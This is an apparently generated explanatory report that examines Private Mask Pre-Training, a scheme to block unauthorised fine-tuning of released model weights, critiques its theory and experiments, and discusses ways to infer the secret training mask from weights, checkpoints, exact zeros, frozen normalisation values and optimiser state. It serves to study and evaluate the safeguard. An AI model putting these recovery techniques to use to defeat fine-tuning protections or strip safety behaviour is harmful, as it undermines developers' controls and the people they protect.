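# Whether Withheld Training Details Such as Sparsity Masks Can Be Inferred from Released Model Weights

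## What does a model release leave out, and what is a sparsity mask?

Developers of large AI models often publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, but withhold much of what they know about how they trained it. Anyone can then download, run and change the model. It is less obvious whether they can also work out the withheld details, but training leaves traces in the weights, and some details may be recoverable from them.

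*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the question practical importance by proposing Private Mask Pre-Training (PMP). Under PMP, a developer trains only a secret subset of the weights but publishes all of them. Keeping the subset secret is meant to make further training by outsiders work poorly. The list that marks the subset is called a sparsity mask, or training mask. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to recover one, so it is important to specify exactly what is secret, what an outsider might have besides the weights, and what would count as success.

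### Weights, gradients and training

NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes weights as numerical values that a model has learned in training to achieve an objective its developers specified. A large language model holds billions of them, arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. Ten are enough to show the mechanics:

```
 0.12   -0.30    0.05    0.22   -0.08
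-0.17    0.09    0.28   -0.04    0.14
```

This matrix turns five input numbers into two outputs. For each output, the program multiplies each input by the matching weight in one row and adds up the products. With inputs 2, 1, 1, 2 and 2, the top row gives 0.24 − 0.30 + 0.05 + 0.44 − 0.16 = 0.27.

Suppose the right answer was 0.77, so the error is 0.27 − 0.77 = −0.5. A loss function measures how large the error is, for instance as half its square, here ½ × (−0.5)² = 0.125. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. For this loss, each weight's gradient is the error times the input that the weight multiplies, so the five gradients of the top row are −1.0, −0.5, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.0. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.04, the row becomes 0.16, −0.28, 0.07, 0.26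 and −0.04, and the output rises from 0.27 to 0.55, which is closer to 0.77.

Pre-training repeats such steps many thousands of times over a very large, general dataset. Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the finished weights and uses a smaller, more specific set of examples. It takes far less computing power than training from scratch, and NTIA notes that people use it both to adapt models to new languages and to remove their safeguards. The developer cannot take the weights back once people have downloaded them.

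Before the first training step, a program draws the ten numbers in the matrix at random. This starting set is the initialisation. The program calculates these random-looking numbers from a single starting number, the random seed. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the manual of a widely used training library, the same seed yields the same series each time a program runs in the same environment. This is not guaranteed across versions or platforms, or between a computer's main processor and its graphics chip (GPU). *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a main processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU produce three different series from one seed, and that on an NVIDIA chip the draws also depend on how the program splits up the work. A seed therefore identifies an initialisation only together with the code and the kind of machine that used it.

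### What developers keep back

Donaghy and colleagues sort models into three tiers: closed models, which the public can use only through the developer's service; open-weight models, whose final weights anyone can download; and open-source models, which also come with the data and the training recipe. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists seventeen components that a release can include or omit. Its lowest class requires the model's architecture, its final weights and some documentation. The middle class adds the code to train, run and evaluate the model. The top class adds the datasets, the code that prepared them and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. White and colleagues say that producers withhold data most often, and in 2024 they described releasing only the architecture and final weights as the norm.

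A weights-only release lacks the training data and the training code. It may also lack the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chose by hand, such as the learning rate and the number of updates. Developers usually withhold the seed, the intermediate checkpoints and the logs as well. They may also withhold the optimiser state. In common training programs, this includes running averages of each weight's past gradients, which are used to set the size of the next step. These averages contain at least as many numbers as the model itself.

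The seventeen components include neither a seed nor a training mask. A seed would normally be included in the training code. A mask has one entry per weight, or about 140 megabytes for a model with 1.1 billion weights, so a developer would have to publish it as a separate file or release everything needed to recompute it.

Leaving out such a file is normal by current standards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether a company discloses every stage of training, the objective of each stage, and code with which others could train the model. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the indicators and the set of companies had changed. Scores varied widely among companies that release weights. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential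 open developers, averaged 30, while IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81.

Some projects publish nearly everything. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* describes a family of models released with full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs, and Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint for every 100 steps of their run. Other projects publish only some of this material. *Reversible Foundations* (2026) describes model repositories that contain only weights, with the training code released separately, and treats the saved logs and checkpoints as internal evidence.

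### Two things called sparsity

PyTorch's documentation page *Sparsity Overview* (2026) describes "sparsity" as an overloaded term. It usually means pruning, in which the developer sets some of a trained model's weights to zero, most commonly those already closest to zero. A pruning mask is a table of ones and zeros in the same shape as the weight matrix. The program multiplies each weight by the matching entry in the mask, so every weight matched with a zero becomes zero. The file stays the same size because the zeros are still stored, but anyone who opens it can see which weights were removed.

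Masked training, the kind that PMP uses, applies the mask to the updates and leaves the weights themselves alone:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask entry × gradient

A weight whose mask entry is one trains as usual, while a weight whose entry is zero keeps its initial value throughout pre-training. The fixed weight still takes part in the computation and still has a gradient. In the worked step above, the third weight of the top row and its neighbour to the left both had a gradient of −0.5. If the mask has a zero for the third weight, that weight stays at 0.05 while its neighbour moves from −0.30 to −0.28.

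The table shows the ten weights over a full invented training run in which seven are trained and three are frozen. It then shows how pruning with the same mask would change the result.

| | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| Initialisation | 0.12, −0.30, 0.05, 0.22, −0.08 | −0.17, 0.09, 0.28, −0.04, 0.14 |
| Mask | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| After masked training | 0.19, −0.26, 0.05, 0.30, −0.11 | −0.25, 0.09, 0.21, 0.03, 0.14 |
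| After pruning with the same mask | 0.19, −0.26, 0, 0.30, −0.11 | −0.25, 0, 0.21, 0.03, 0 |

A PMP developer publishes only the third line. It looks like any other set of weights, with no zeros to reveal the mask. Specialists call such a file "dense", since only the updates that produced it were sparse. PMP therefore also differs from what PyTorch calls sparse training, in which the developer trains a sparse model from scratch.

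Sparsity figures can also mislead because sources define them differently. In PyTorch, the sparsity level is the percentage of zeros, so the mask in the table is 30% sparse. Wang and colleagues use "sparsity ratio" for the share of ones, which gives the same mask a ratio of 0.7. In this report, "mask ratio" always means the share of trained weights, and the default for PMP is 0.7.

### What an outsider may know

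The least informed outsider has the released weights and the code that runs them, and may not suspect that a mask ever existed. When Wang and colleagues discuss detection, they assume roughly this kind of adversary, one who can observe gradients but does not know the mask, the mask ratio or the typical sizes of gradients that masking produces.

A reader of their paper already knows the method and, if the developer kept the default, the ratio. That reader can train a small model the same way with a mask they chose, and study how trained and frozen weights differ when they know which are which.

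Access to similar data also helps because a gradient depends on the examples that produce it, as the worked step shows. An outsider with text much like the developer's can compute gradients much like those of the original training. Such text is easy to get for the models in the PMP paper, which Wang and colleagues trained on SlimPajama-6B, a text collection that anyone can download.

An outsider is best placed with either an earlier checkpoint or the seed, together with enough of the code and hardware details to use the seed. Either one provides a second set of weights to compare with the released ones. In the table, subtracting the first line from the third leaves exactly zero in three places, and those are the frozen weights. This works as long as nothing else in the training procedure changed them. It does not require replaying the whole run, which would be much harder. Donaghy and colleagues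 explain that computers round after every addition, so the order of a long sum changes its last digits, and two people following the same recipe on different machines end up with slightly different weights.

Wang and colleagues publish their seed, 42, and their hyperparameters in an appendix. This is good scientific practice, but a company that relied on PMP would be unlikely to do the same. Still, the adversary Wang and colleagues assume knows less than a careful reader of their paper.

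A developer could also reveal the mask by accident by releasing two checkpoints from different points in the run, for the reason just given. Releasing the optimiser state might reveal it too. If the training program sets the gradients of frozen weights to zero before passing them to the optimiser, the running averages for those weights stay at zero. White and colleagues ask for the final optimiser state, where there is one, even in their lowest class of openness, so a developer would have to fall short of that standard to keep a mask private.

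### Scoring a recovered mask

There are 120 ways to choose seven weights out of ten. With a billion weights, there are far too many possible masks to search, so an outsider has to judge whether each weight is in the mask from the available evidence. Mask recovery means making these judgments more accurately than is possible from the mask ratio alone, which is a higher baseline than one might expect.

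Accuracy is the share of weights that the outsider classifies correctly. At a ratio of 0.7, someone who calls every weight "trained" is right about 70% of them and has learned nothing. To find the frozen weights, the outsider has to commit to a guess that marks some weights as frozen, and the natural choice is a mask with the right proportion of ones. Suppose the outsider fills in such a mask at random. The guess and the true mask both say "trained" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the weights, and both say "frozen" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The two masks agree on 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 of all weights. (Agreement between a guess and the true mask is the same number as the accuracy of the guess.)

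Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the number of weights that both masks mark as trained, divided by the number that at least one marks as trained, so it ignores weights that both mark as frozen. For the random guess, both masks mark 0.49 of the weights as trained and 0.09 as frozen, so the IoU is 0.49 / (1 − 0.09), or about 0.54. Wang and colleagues use IoU to decide when the mask has settled during a short warm-up phase. They accept a mask once its IoU with the previous mask has stayed at or above 0.99 for five steps. With 70% of the weights trained, this means that successive masks differ on at most about 0.7% of the weights.

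| Guess, at a mask ratio of 0.7 | Accuracy or agreement | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every weight "trained" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random mask with 70% ones | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Worst possible mask with 70% ones | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| The true mask | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last column averages the share of trained weights that the guess gets right and the share of frozen weights that it gets right. Both uninformed guesses score one half, which makes this the easiest of the three measures to read.

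A guess with the right proportion of ones can carry real information and still score below 70%, the accuracy of answering "all trained". At 65% accuracy, for example, it is well above its own baseline of 58% but below the "all trained" answer. Its accuracy exceeds 70% only when its IoU exceeds about 0.65. On the ten-weight matrix, a guess that correctly freezes the third and tenth weights but freezes the fifth instead of the seventh agrees with the true mask on eight of the ten weights and has an IoU of 6/8, or 0.75.

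The number of weights also makes the score harder to interpret. With 1.1 billion weights, the agreement of a random mask varies by chance by only about a thousandth of a percentage point, so a score of 58.1% would be overwhelming evidence of some signal but nearly useless to someone who wanted the mask itself.

An outsider could get a better score without being able to tell one weight from another within a layer. PMP picks its trained weights across the whole model, so the ratio can vary between layers. If half of a model's weights were in layers with a ratio of 0.9 and the other half in layers with a ratio of 0.5, a random mask with the same ratio in each layer would agree with the true one on 66% of weights. A claim of recovery therefore needs a baseline for each layer as well as one for the model.

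## How is a secret mask meant to stop outsiders from fine-tuning a model?

Wang and colleagues want developers to be able to publish a model that anyone can run but only approved partners can usefully train further. They worry that with ordinary open releases, outsiders can profit from a model that someone else spent a great deal to build, because fine-tuning is cheap. They also worry that outsiders can retrain the model on violent or extremist material, which may damage the original developer's reputation.

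Earlier defences were designed to block fine-tuning for particular uses. SOPHON (Deng and colleagues, 2024) simulates fine-tuning in a domain the developer wants to restrict and constrains the gradients it would follow. Moderator, a method for image generators, makes the model unlearn a domain the developer names. IMMA and other "immunisation" methods add disturbances that make particular concepts hard to learn. Wang and colleagues object that these methods require the developer to know what outsiders will try, and often to have examples of it. PMP doesn't require this knowledge, because the developer uses pre-training to create an obstacle to fine-tuning in general.

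### Choosing the mask and training with it

The developer starts from a random initialisation and runs a warm-up of 500 steps on a small part of the training text. At every step the program computes each weight's gradient on one batch of text, ranks all the weights in the model by the absolute size of their gradients and marks the top 70%. In the top row of the earlier worked example, the five gradients are −1.0, −0.5, −0.5, −1.0 and −1.0. If those five weights were the whole model and the ratio were 60%, the mask would keep the first, fourth and fifth. Because the ranking covers the whole model, a layer with small gradients can end up mostly frozen.

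Each step produces a new candidate mask. The developer accepts the first one to pass the stability test, which requires an IoU of at least 0.99 for five steps. The main training run then starts from the initial weights, uses the full dataset and updates only the weights in the mask. In a model of 1.1 billion weights, training updates about 770 million and leaves about 330 million at their random starting values. It has to adjust the trained weights to work with these fixed values.

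After the release, a partner who receives the mask can fine-tune only the 770 million trained weights. Anyone else lacks the mask, and ordinary fine-tuning changes every weight, including the 330 million that pre-training never touched. PMP relies on changes to those 330 million weights harming the model.

### Lottery tickets

The selection rule comes from research on pruning. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) trained small image classifiers, deleted the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained again. The pruned networks matched the originals' accuracy without needing more training steps. Frankle and Carbin called such a subnetwork a "winning ticket" because they hypothesized that a large random network contains many subnetworks, a few of which happen to start with values that train well.

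In Frankle and Carbin's network for recognising handwritten digits, a ticket with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network, and accuracy held up until only about 3% of the weights were left. When they kept the same mask but drew new starting values, accuracy fell below the full network's while 21% of the weights remained. A ticket is therefore a mask together with a particular initialisation, which is why PMP returns to the initial weights after the warm-up.

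Their method takes a lot of compute, since one has to train the full network to find out which part would have been enough. You, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *Drawing early-bird tickets* that good masks appear much earlier in training. On standard image datasets, masks they drew by the 20th of 160 passes over the data already gave subnetworks that trained to high accuracy. They compared masks from successive passes and stopped when the last five distances were all below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021) adapted the idea to the language model BERT in *EarlyBERT*, and *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) lists further applications to image generators and graph networks.

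Wang and colleagues cite EarlyBERT for their criterion, but they judge the importance of single weights, using gradients from a single batch. In the earlier work, You and colleagues removed whole channels of an image network, and Chen and colleagues removed whole attention heads and neurons. Both teams judged importance by scaling coefficients that the network learned along with its weights. Single-batch gradients are noisy because each batch contains different text, so a rule that lets fewer than 1% of mask entries change between batches looks hard to satisfy. Wang and colleagues do not report how soon a mask satisfied it. The evidence for early-bird tickets therefore supports PMP's masks only weakly.

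PMP also differs from lottery-ticket work in leaving the losing weights at random values instead of setting them to zero. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches on digit recognition and small photographs. The networks did significantly better with the untrained weights frozen at zero, except perhaps when pruned very heavily. The paper's explanation was that the pruning rule tends to pick weights that were moving towards zero anyway, so setting them to zero has part of the effect of training. PMP's rule ignores which way a weight is moving. If the result carries over to language models, a PMP model loses some quality by leaving 30% of its weights at random values.

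It is also unclear whether it matters much which weights are chosen. In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) examined several methods that select weights before training. Randomly shuffling the selection within each layer did no harm and sometimes helped, so the only useful information was how many weights each method kept per layer. PMP is close to these methods because it selects its weights at most a few hundred steps into training. *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters* (2025) notes that for larger networks, including Transformers (the architecture of current language models), later researchers found winning tickets by resetting weights to their values from some way into training, whereas PMP resets them to their initial values. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) still describes identifying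 tickets before training as impractical.

PMP could still work as a safeguard without a winning ticket. It needs only a set of trained weights, a set of untrained weights, and some reason why changing the untrained weights would spoil fine-tuning.

### The theoretical argument

Wang and colleagues assume that pre-training continues until no small change to the trained weights would lower the average loss on the training text. They call this a conditional optimum, because the trained weights are optimal given the random values of the frozen ones. The gradient is then zero for every trained weight, but it can be nonzero for the frozen weights, which training never adjusted.

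They then assume that the loss is fairly flat along the trained weights, which long training has settled, and curves noticeably upwards along the frozen ones. Curvature is the rate at which the slope of the loss changes as a weight moves. Where it is high, even a short step can overshoot the minimum and raise the loss. If so, an outsider who updates every weight keeps raising the loss by moving the frozen ones, while a partner with the mask can avoid this by updating only the trained weights.

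Their Proposition 1 states this as an inequality for one step of gradient descent on the fine-tuning loss, which they write as the pre-training loss plus a term for the new task. They claim that if the step sometimes moves the frozen weights, then for a small enough step size η, the expected pre-training loss after the step is at least its old value plus cη², where c is a positive constant.

This does not follow from their assumptions. Let G be the gradient of the pre-training loss on the frozen weights, D the extra gradient that the new task adds on the same weights, and C the expected curvature along the step (in their notation, the average of gᵀHg). The expected change in the pre-training loss is then approximately

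−η × G·(G + D) + ½ × η² × C

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The trained weights drop out of the first part because their pre-training gradient is zero. Halving the step size halves the first part but quarters the second, so for small enough steps the first part decides whether the loss rises or falls. If G·(G + D) is positive, the loss falls, which contradicts the proposition. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in their proof sketch that the first-order part "has no guaranteed sign", and then draw their conclusion from the curvature part alone.

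A model with two weights shows the problem. Let the pre-training loss be 0.05x² + (y − 1)², where x is the trained weight and y is a frozen weight with the value 0.5. Training brings x to 0 and leaves a loss of 0.25. The curvature is 0.1 along x and 2 along y, as the assumption requires, and the gradient on y is −1. If the new task adds no gradient, a step with η = 0.1 moves y to 0.6 and the loss drops to 0.16. The loss would rise above 0.25 only with a step size above 1. But if the new task adds an opposing gradient of 3 on y, a step with η = 0.1 moves y to 0.3 and the loss rises to 0.49.

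The proposition therefore needs a further condition. One sufficient condition is that C is positive and the new task conflicts with the pre-training text so strongly on the frozen weights that G·(G + D) is negative. With C positive, a step larger than 2G·(G + D)/C would also be enough, but the proposition is explicitly about small steps. G could also be zero, but then the model is at a stationary point for all its weights, like an ordinary model at the end of its training, and the same inequality holds for any ordinary model with positive curvature along the step. The stated assumption does not determine the sign of C either, because C includes interactions between trained and frozen weights, which the assumption leaves open.

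The choice of metric is a more basic weakness. Wang and colleagues define the gain from fine-tuning as the improvement in the *pre-training* loss, and call a model non-fine-tunable if that gain stays small. But someone who fine-tunes a model to sort film reviews cares how well it does that, and will hardly mind if it gets slightly worse at predicting web text. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an ordinary model that had fully minimised its pre-training loss could gain nothing and would count as perfectly non-fine-tunable. A PMP model would have more room to gain, because adjusting its frozen weights could still lower that loss.

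Wang and colleagues support the curvature assumption with a plot of the loss as they move the trained model along two random directions. The loss stays low along the direction that changes only trained weights but climbs steeply along the one that changes all the weights, even for displacements of about 0.1. This is evidence that randomly changing the frozen weights does damage, at least for the one pair of directions they plot. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, where the steps follow a gradient and so initially reduce the fine-tuning loss. The steep climb is also slightly surprising, because the developer froze the weights with the smallest gradients, to which the loss was least sensitive at the time.

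The optimiser may matter more than Proposition 1 suggests. In plain gradient descent, a weight with a tiny gradient barely moves. Wang and colleagues pre-trained with AdamW, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move about as far as any other. If an outsider fine-tunes with AdamW, as is usual, the frozen weights could move a good deal, almost at random. This is conjecture, but it is a more plausible way for fine-tuning to harm the model than the one in Proposition 1. Fine-tuning a PMP model with plain gradient descent would test it.

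### How much fine-tuning still works

Since the theory does not establish that fine-tuning must fail, the case for PMP depends on the experiments. Wang and colleagues used two language model designs: GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights in 22 layers. They trained each design from scratch once in the ordinary way and once with PMP, using the same amount of training for both. Each TinyLlama run took 20,000 updates on a single NVIDIA H20 chip. Each update used 32 sequences of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), for a total of about 164 million tokens.

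They then fine-tuned every model, without the mask, on the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language tests from 2018. In SST-2 the model decides whether a film review is positive, in QNLI whether a passage answers a question, and in MNLI whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. The table gives the TinyLlama scores before and after it, in per cent, with gains and averages calculated from those scores.

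| Task | Ordinary model | Gain | PMP model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 37.0 → 68.4 | 31.4 | 63.7 → 61.6 | −2.0 |
| SST-2 | 50.7 → 83.1 | 32.5 | 50.8 → 76.0 | 25.2 |
| MRPC | 31.6 → 71.3 | 39.7 | 40.2 → 69.4 | 29.2 |
| QQP | 36.8 → 86.5 | 49.7 | 38.7 → 78.2 | 39.5 |
| STS-B | 16.1 → 32.5 | 16.3 | 16.5 → 22.4 | 5.9 |
| MNLI (familiar genres) | 36.8 → 71.2 | 34.4 | 32.8 → 59.5 | 26.7 |
| MNLI (new genres) | 33.4 → 71.3 | 38.0 | 32.6 → 58.5 | 25.9 |
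| QNLI | 50.6 → 79.4 | 28.8 | 50.7 → 63.8 | 13.0 |
| RTE | 52.7 → 54.2 | 1.4 | 53.8 → 46.6 | −7.2 |
| Average | 38.4 → 68.6 | 30.2 | 42.2 → 59.6 | 17.4 |

After fine-tuning, the PMP model scores lower than the ordinary model on every task, but PMP is far from preventing fine-tuning. On average, the PMP model gains 57% as much as the ordinary model. If anything, that figure is too low, because it includes CoLA, where the PMP model started 27 points ahead for no obvious reason and so had less to gain. Without CoLA, the figure is 66%. On SST-2, the PMP model gains 25 points and the ordinary model 32. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, the PMP model gains four fifths as much as the ordinary model, and on QNLI and STS-B it gains less than half as much. On CoLA and RTE, the PMP model scores lower after fine-tuning than before, though on RTE the ordinary model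 gained only 1.4 points.

Many outsiders fine-tune with LoRA, a method that needs fewer computing resources because it keeps the released weights fixed and trains small extra matrices, whose product is added to them. With LoRA, the outcome for TinyLlama was nearly the same as with full fine-tuning, and 59% of the average gain survived. In the GPT-2 experiments, only 24% of the gain survived with full fine-tuning and 43% with LoRA, but these lower figures are weak evidence for PMP because full fine-tuning did little even for the ordinary GPT-2. It improved that model by only 9 points on average, and by between half a point and 3 points on QNLI and the two versions of MNLI. On QQP, the ordinary model scored 57% after full fine-tuning but 78% after LoRA, which suggests that the full fine-tuning recipe was not working well.

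On TinyLlama, Wang and colleagues also tried three common learning rates and found about the same gap at each. Fine-tuning for more passes over the task data did not close it either. These are the obvious things for an outsider to try, so both results count in PMP's favour.

They tested the mask ratio only on QNLI, from 0.9 down to 0.5. They report that the gain from fine-tuning dropped sharply as soon as they applied any mask and stayed low throughout the range. That sounds more like an on-off switch than the continuous control they describe over how much fine-tuning the developer suppresses. If freezing a tenth of the weights removes most of the gain, it would be useful to know which tenth, and whether the same thing happens on another task.

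In another test, they replaced the early-bird mask with a random one of the same size. The model became easier to fine-tune on most tasks and slightly worse before fine-tuning. They conclude that the early-bird mask concentrates what the model learns into a well-organised subnetwork, which outsiders disrupt when they fine-tune. But a random mask also changes how many weights each layer trains, and in the pruning methods that Frankle and colleagues studied, those layer proportions accounted for the masks' entire effect. Shuffling the early-bird mask within each layer would separate the two explanations, because it keeps the proportions the same.

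Finally, Wang and colleagues compared authorised and unauthorised fine-tuning. Partners with the mask did as well as or better than outsiders on every task, with the largest differences on CoLA, QQP, STS-B and MNLI. The researchers claim only that the mask "can partially mitigate" the damage, so the model is still harder for partners to adapt than an ordinary one. The same is true for developers, who fine-tune pre-trained models to turn them into assistants.

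### Could something else explain the gap?

A simpler explanation for these results is that the PMP model learned less during pre-training. It had 30% fewer weights to adjust and trained on the same amount of text. A weaker model generally scores lower after fine-tuning, with or without a secret mask.

Wang and colleagues answer that PMP leaves the released model's abilities intact, but their scores before fine-tuning cannot show this. SST-2 and QNLI each have two possible answers. On SST-2 the ordinary TinyLlama scores 50.7% and the PMP version 50.8%, and on QNLI both are within a point of 50%. MNLI has three possible answers, and both models score close to a third. Both models are therefore scoring at chance on these tasks, and their scores would match even if their abilities differed. The 27-point advantage on CoLA is probably also an accident, because a classifier that has seen no examples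 of a task can easily favour one answer, and its score then depends on how common that answer is. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, the ordinary TinyLlama scores 31.62% before fine-tuning and the ordinary GPT-2 scores 68.38% after LoRA. These add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one model answered "no" to every pair and the other answered "yes". If so, the fine-tuned TinyLlama models, at 69% and 71%, have barely improved on a constant answer, and the large MRPC gains in the table mean very little.

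Wang and colleagues do not report the models' loss on text that neither had seen. With that number, one could compare a PMP model to an ordinary model with the same loss, perhaps one whose training was stopped early. If the PMP model still fine-tuned worse, that would be evidence against the simpler explanation.

The closest outside experiment points away from PMP's mechanism. Thangarasa, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPDF*, were trying to save computing power. They pre-trained GPT models with a random 50% or 75% of the weights held at zero, and then compared two ways of fine-tuning. One updated only the weights that had taken part in pre-training, as an authorised partner would. The other released all of them, as an outsider would. Updating everything worked better on all three tasks on which they made the comparison. For GPT-2 Small with 75% of the weights at zero, on a task of turning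 structured data into sentences, the model lost 1.48 points against an ordinary model when they updated only the trained weights, and 0.78 when they updated all of them. (The points are BLEU, a measure of overlap with sentences that people wrote.)

PMP's theory should also apply to the work of Thangarasa and colleagues, who trained some weights while holding the others at zero, because Proposition 1 doesn't depend on whether the fixed values are zero or random. Yet their fine-tuning worked better when it could also change the never-trained weights. Two differences might explain this. A weight at zero contributes nothing to the model's output, so the trained weights don't learn to depend on it, whereas PMP's trained weights adapt to the frozen random values, which an outsider's fine-tuning then changes. Thangarasa and colleagues also chose their masks at random, which according to Wang and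 colleagues weakens the effect. One could settle this by pre-training with PMP's mask and the frozen weights at zero, then fine-tuning with and without the mask.

Third, outsiders might do better with a different recipe. *Accurate Neural Network Pruning Requires Rethinking Sparse Optimization* (2023) reports that pruned language models end up undertrained when fine-tuned with settings meant for ordinary models, and that they usually need much higher learning rates. A PMP model is not pruned, and the flat results across three learning rates count against this explanation, but all three rates were common choices for ordinary models. Wang and colleagues also did not test the most direct remedy, which is to continue pre-training on general text with all weights trainable before starting on the new task. If the obstacle is that some weights never adapted to the rest, this would let them adapt.

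The comparison between partners and outsiders also lacks a control. Partners, who have the mask, update 70% of the weights, while outsiders update 100%, and changing fewer weights might help by itself, for instance by reducing overfitting on a small dataset. To show that knowing the secret mask matters, Wang and colleagues would need a third group that fine-tunes with a random 70% mask. That group would still update about 70% of the weights that the real mask freezes, so if PMP works as they describe, it should do clearly worse than the partners. It might not, because *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in ordinary pre-trained language models, a random subset of the weights is enough for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, as long as the subset is not too small. An outsider who did nearly as well with a random mask would not need to recover the real one.

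### Small models, a short run and no harmful data

Wang and colleagues trained TinyLlama very briefly, on 164 million tokens. Thangarasa and colleagues followed a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight, which comes to 22 billion tokens for a model of this size, so the TinyLlama run used less than 1% of that amount. The short training led to weak results after fine-tuning. The ordinary TinyLlama reached 83% on SST-2 and 79% on QNLI, whereas Chen and colleagues report 92% and 91% for BERT-Base, an older model with well under a third as many weights.

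With so little training, the trained weights were probably far from the conditional optimum that the theory assumes, and it is hard to say how a full run would change the effect of PMP. The effect might grow, because the trained weights would have time to become far more specialised than the frozen ones. It might also shrink, because Thangarasa and colleagues found that sparse pre-training harmed their larger model less than their smaller one. With 75% of weights at zero, performance on their hardest data-to-text task dropped by 1.33 points in the model with 125 million weights and by 0.75 points in the one with 1.3 billion.

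Repeating the experiments would also help. Wang and colleagues report one score per condition, from a single random seed and without error bars, and some of the differences are small in absolute terms. The RTE validation set has only 277 examples, so the drop from 54.2% to 46.6% amounts to 21 answers. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the results are consistent across tasks. But all nine results for a given model come from the same pair of pre-training runs, so a difference between those two runs would affect all nine.

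Nobody has tested PMP against harmful fine-tuning, the kind that gives it a safety rationale. Wang and colleagues tested it on GLUE, which consists of sorting and rating sentences, and did not fine-tune any model on harmful text. Their models had never learned to refuse a request, so they had no safeguards to remove. A seven-point reduction in accuracy on film reviews may matter to a company that wants to charge for adaptation, but a comparable handicap might not stop someone who wants a model to give dangerous instructions, since that person may be content with a model that adapts imperfectly. Wang and colleagues offer even less support for the claim that the mask would stay secret. Their one-paragraph argument assumes an adversary who looks only at gradients.

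## Can the mask be read from the weight values?

An outsider can also look for the mask in the released weights themselves. How much they reveal depends mostly on the values of the untrained weights and on whether the outsider has anything to compare the released weights with.

### Exact zeros

In a pruned model, the weights removed by the mask are exactly zero. These zeros are a reliable sign of the mask because a weight in the usual 32-bit format can take billions of values, so training almost never leaves one at exactly zero.

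Deleting the mask file doesn't hide which weights were pruned. During pruning, PyTorch's built-in tool stores the original weights and the mask as two separate tables. When the developer makes the pruning permanent, the tool multiplies the tables together and discards the mask, but the zeros stay in the exported weights.

The same is true of models that a developer trains with some weights held at zero, as Thangarasa and colleagues did. If fine-tuning then updates all the weights, the exact zeros disappear, but the mask may still be easy to guess. Suppose fine-tuning moves the former zeros by about 0.001, while the other weights are typically about 0.03 in magnitude. Guessing that every weight below 0.003 in magnitude was held at zero would find nearly all the former zeros and mislabel only about 8% of the rest.

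Heavy compression can obscure the mask by rounding unpruned weights to zero. A 4-bit format might allow only 15 values for each block of weights. If the largest weight in a block is 0.1, those values are about 0.014 apart, and every weight smaller than about 0.007 in magnitude becomes zero. With a typical weight size of 0.03, about 19% of the unpruned weights become zero.

PMP leaves its frozen weights at random values, except perhaps in the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model using adjustable multipliers. Standard code starts every multiplier at exactly 1. The ranking that Wang and colleagues use presumably includes these multipliers, and any that the mask freezes are still exactly 1 at release. A TinyLlama model has 45 normalisation layers with 2,048 multipliers each, or 92,160 in total. That is less than 0.01% of its weights, and the rule may freeze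 few of them if their gradients are large. But in a 32-bit file, even a few dozen multipliers at exactly 1 would suggest that the developer had frozen part of the model, which the adversary in the PMP paper is assumed not to suspect. A developer could avoid this by training all the multipliers.

### Subtracting a public checkpoint

A developer could also start from someone else's public model and train only a secret subset of its weights. This would probably work, since *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* found that a random subset is often enough for fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good answers. But an outsider could soon find the mask by downloading the starting model and subtracting it from the new one, as in the ten-weight example.

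Rounding makes this less exact. Developers often release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Around 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. If a weight starts on one of these values and changes by less than half that gap, it rounds back to its starting value, and the outsider mistakes it for a frozen weight.

Reinforcement learning makes such false matches likely because its learning rates are often around one millionth. At that rate, 50 AdamW steps in the same direction move a weight by about 0.00005, too little to show up in the released values. Large weights are affected most, since the gaps between neighbouring values are four times as wide around 0.1 as around 0.02. The problem is worse if the training program doesn't keep a more precise copy of the weights, because each small step is rounded away before the steps can add up,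 and the weight never moves.

If nothing else altered the file, a weight that changed was certainly trained, but an unchanged weight may have been trained or frozen. Suppose that the mask ratio is 0.7, so 70% of the weights are trained, and that 20% of those round back to their old values. Then 30% + 14% = 44% of all weights are unchanged, and only 68% of those were frozen. An outsider who labels every unchanged weight as frozen would still be right about 86% of all weights. A simple count of unchanged weights can therefore exaggerate how sparse an update was.

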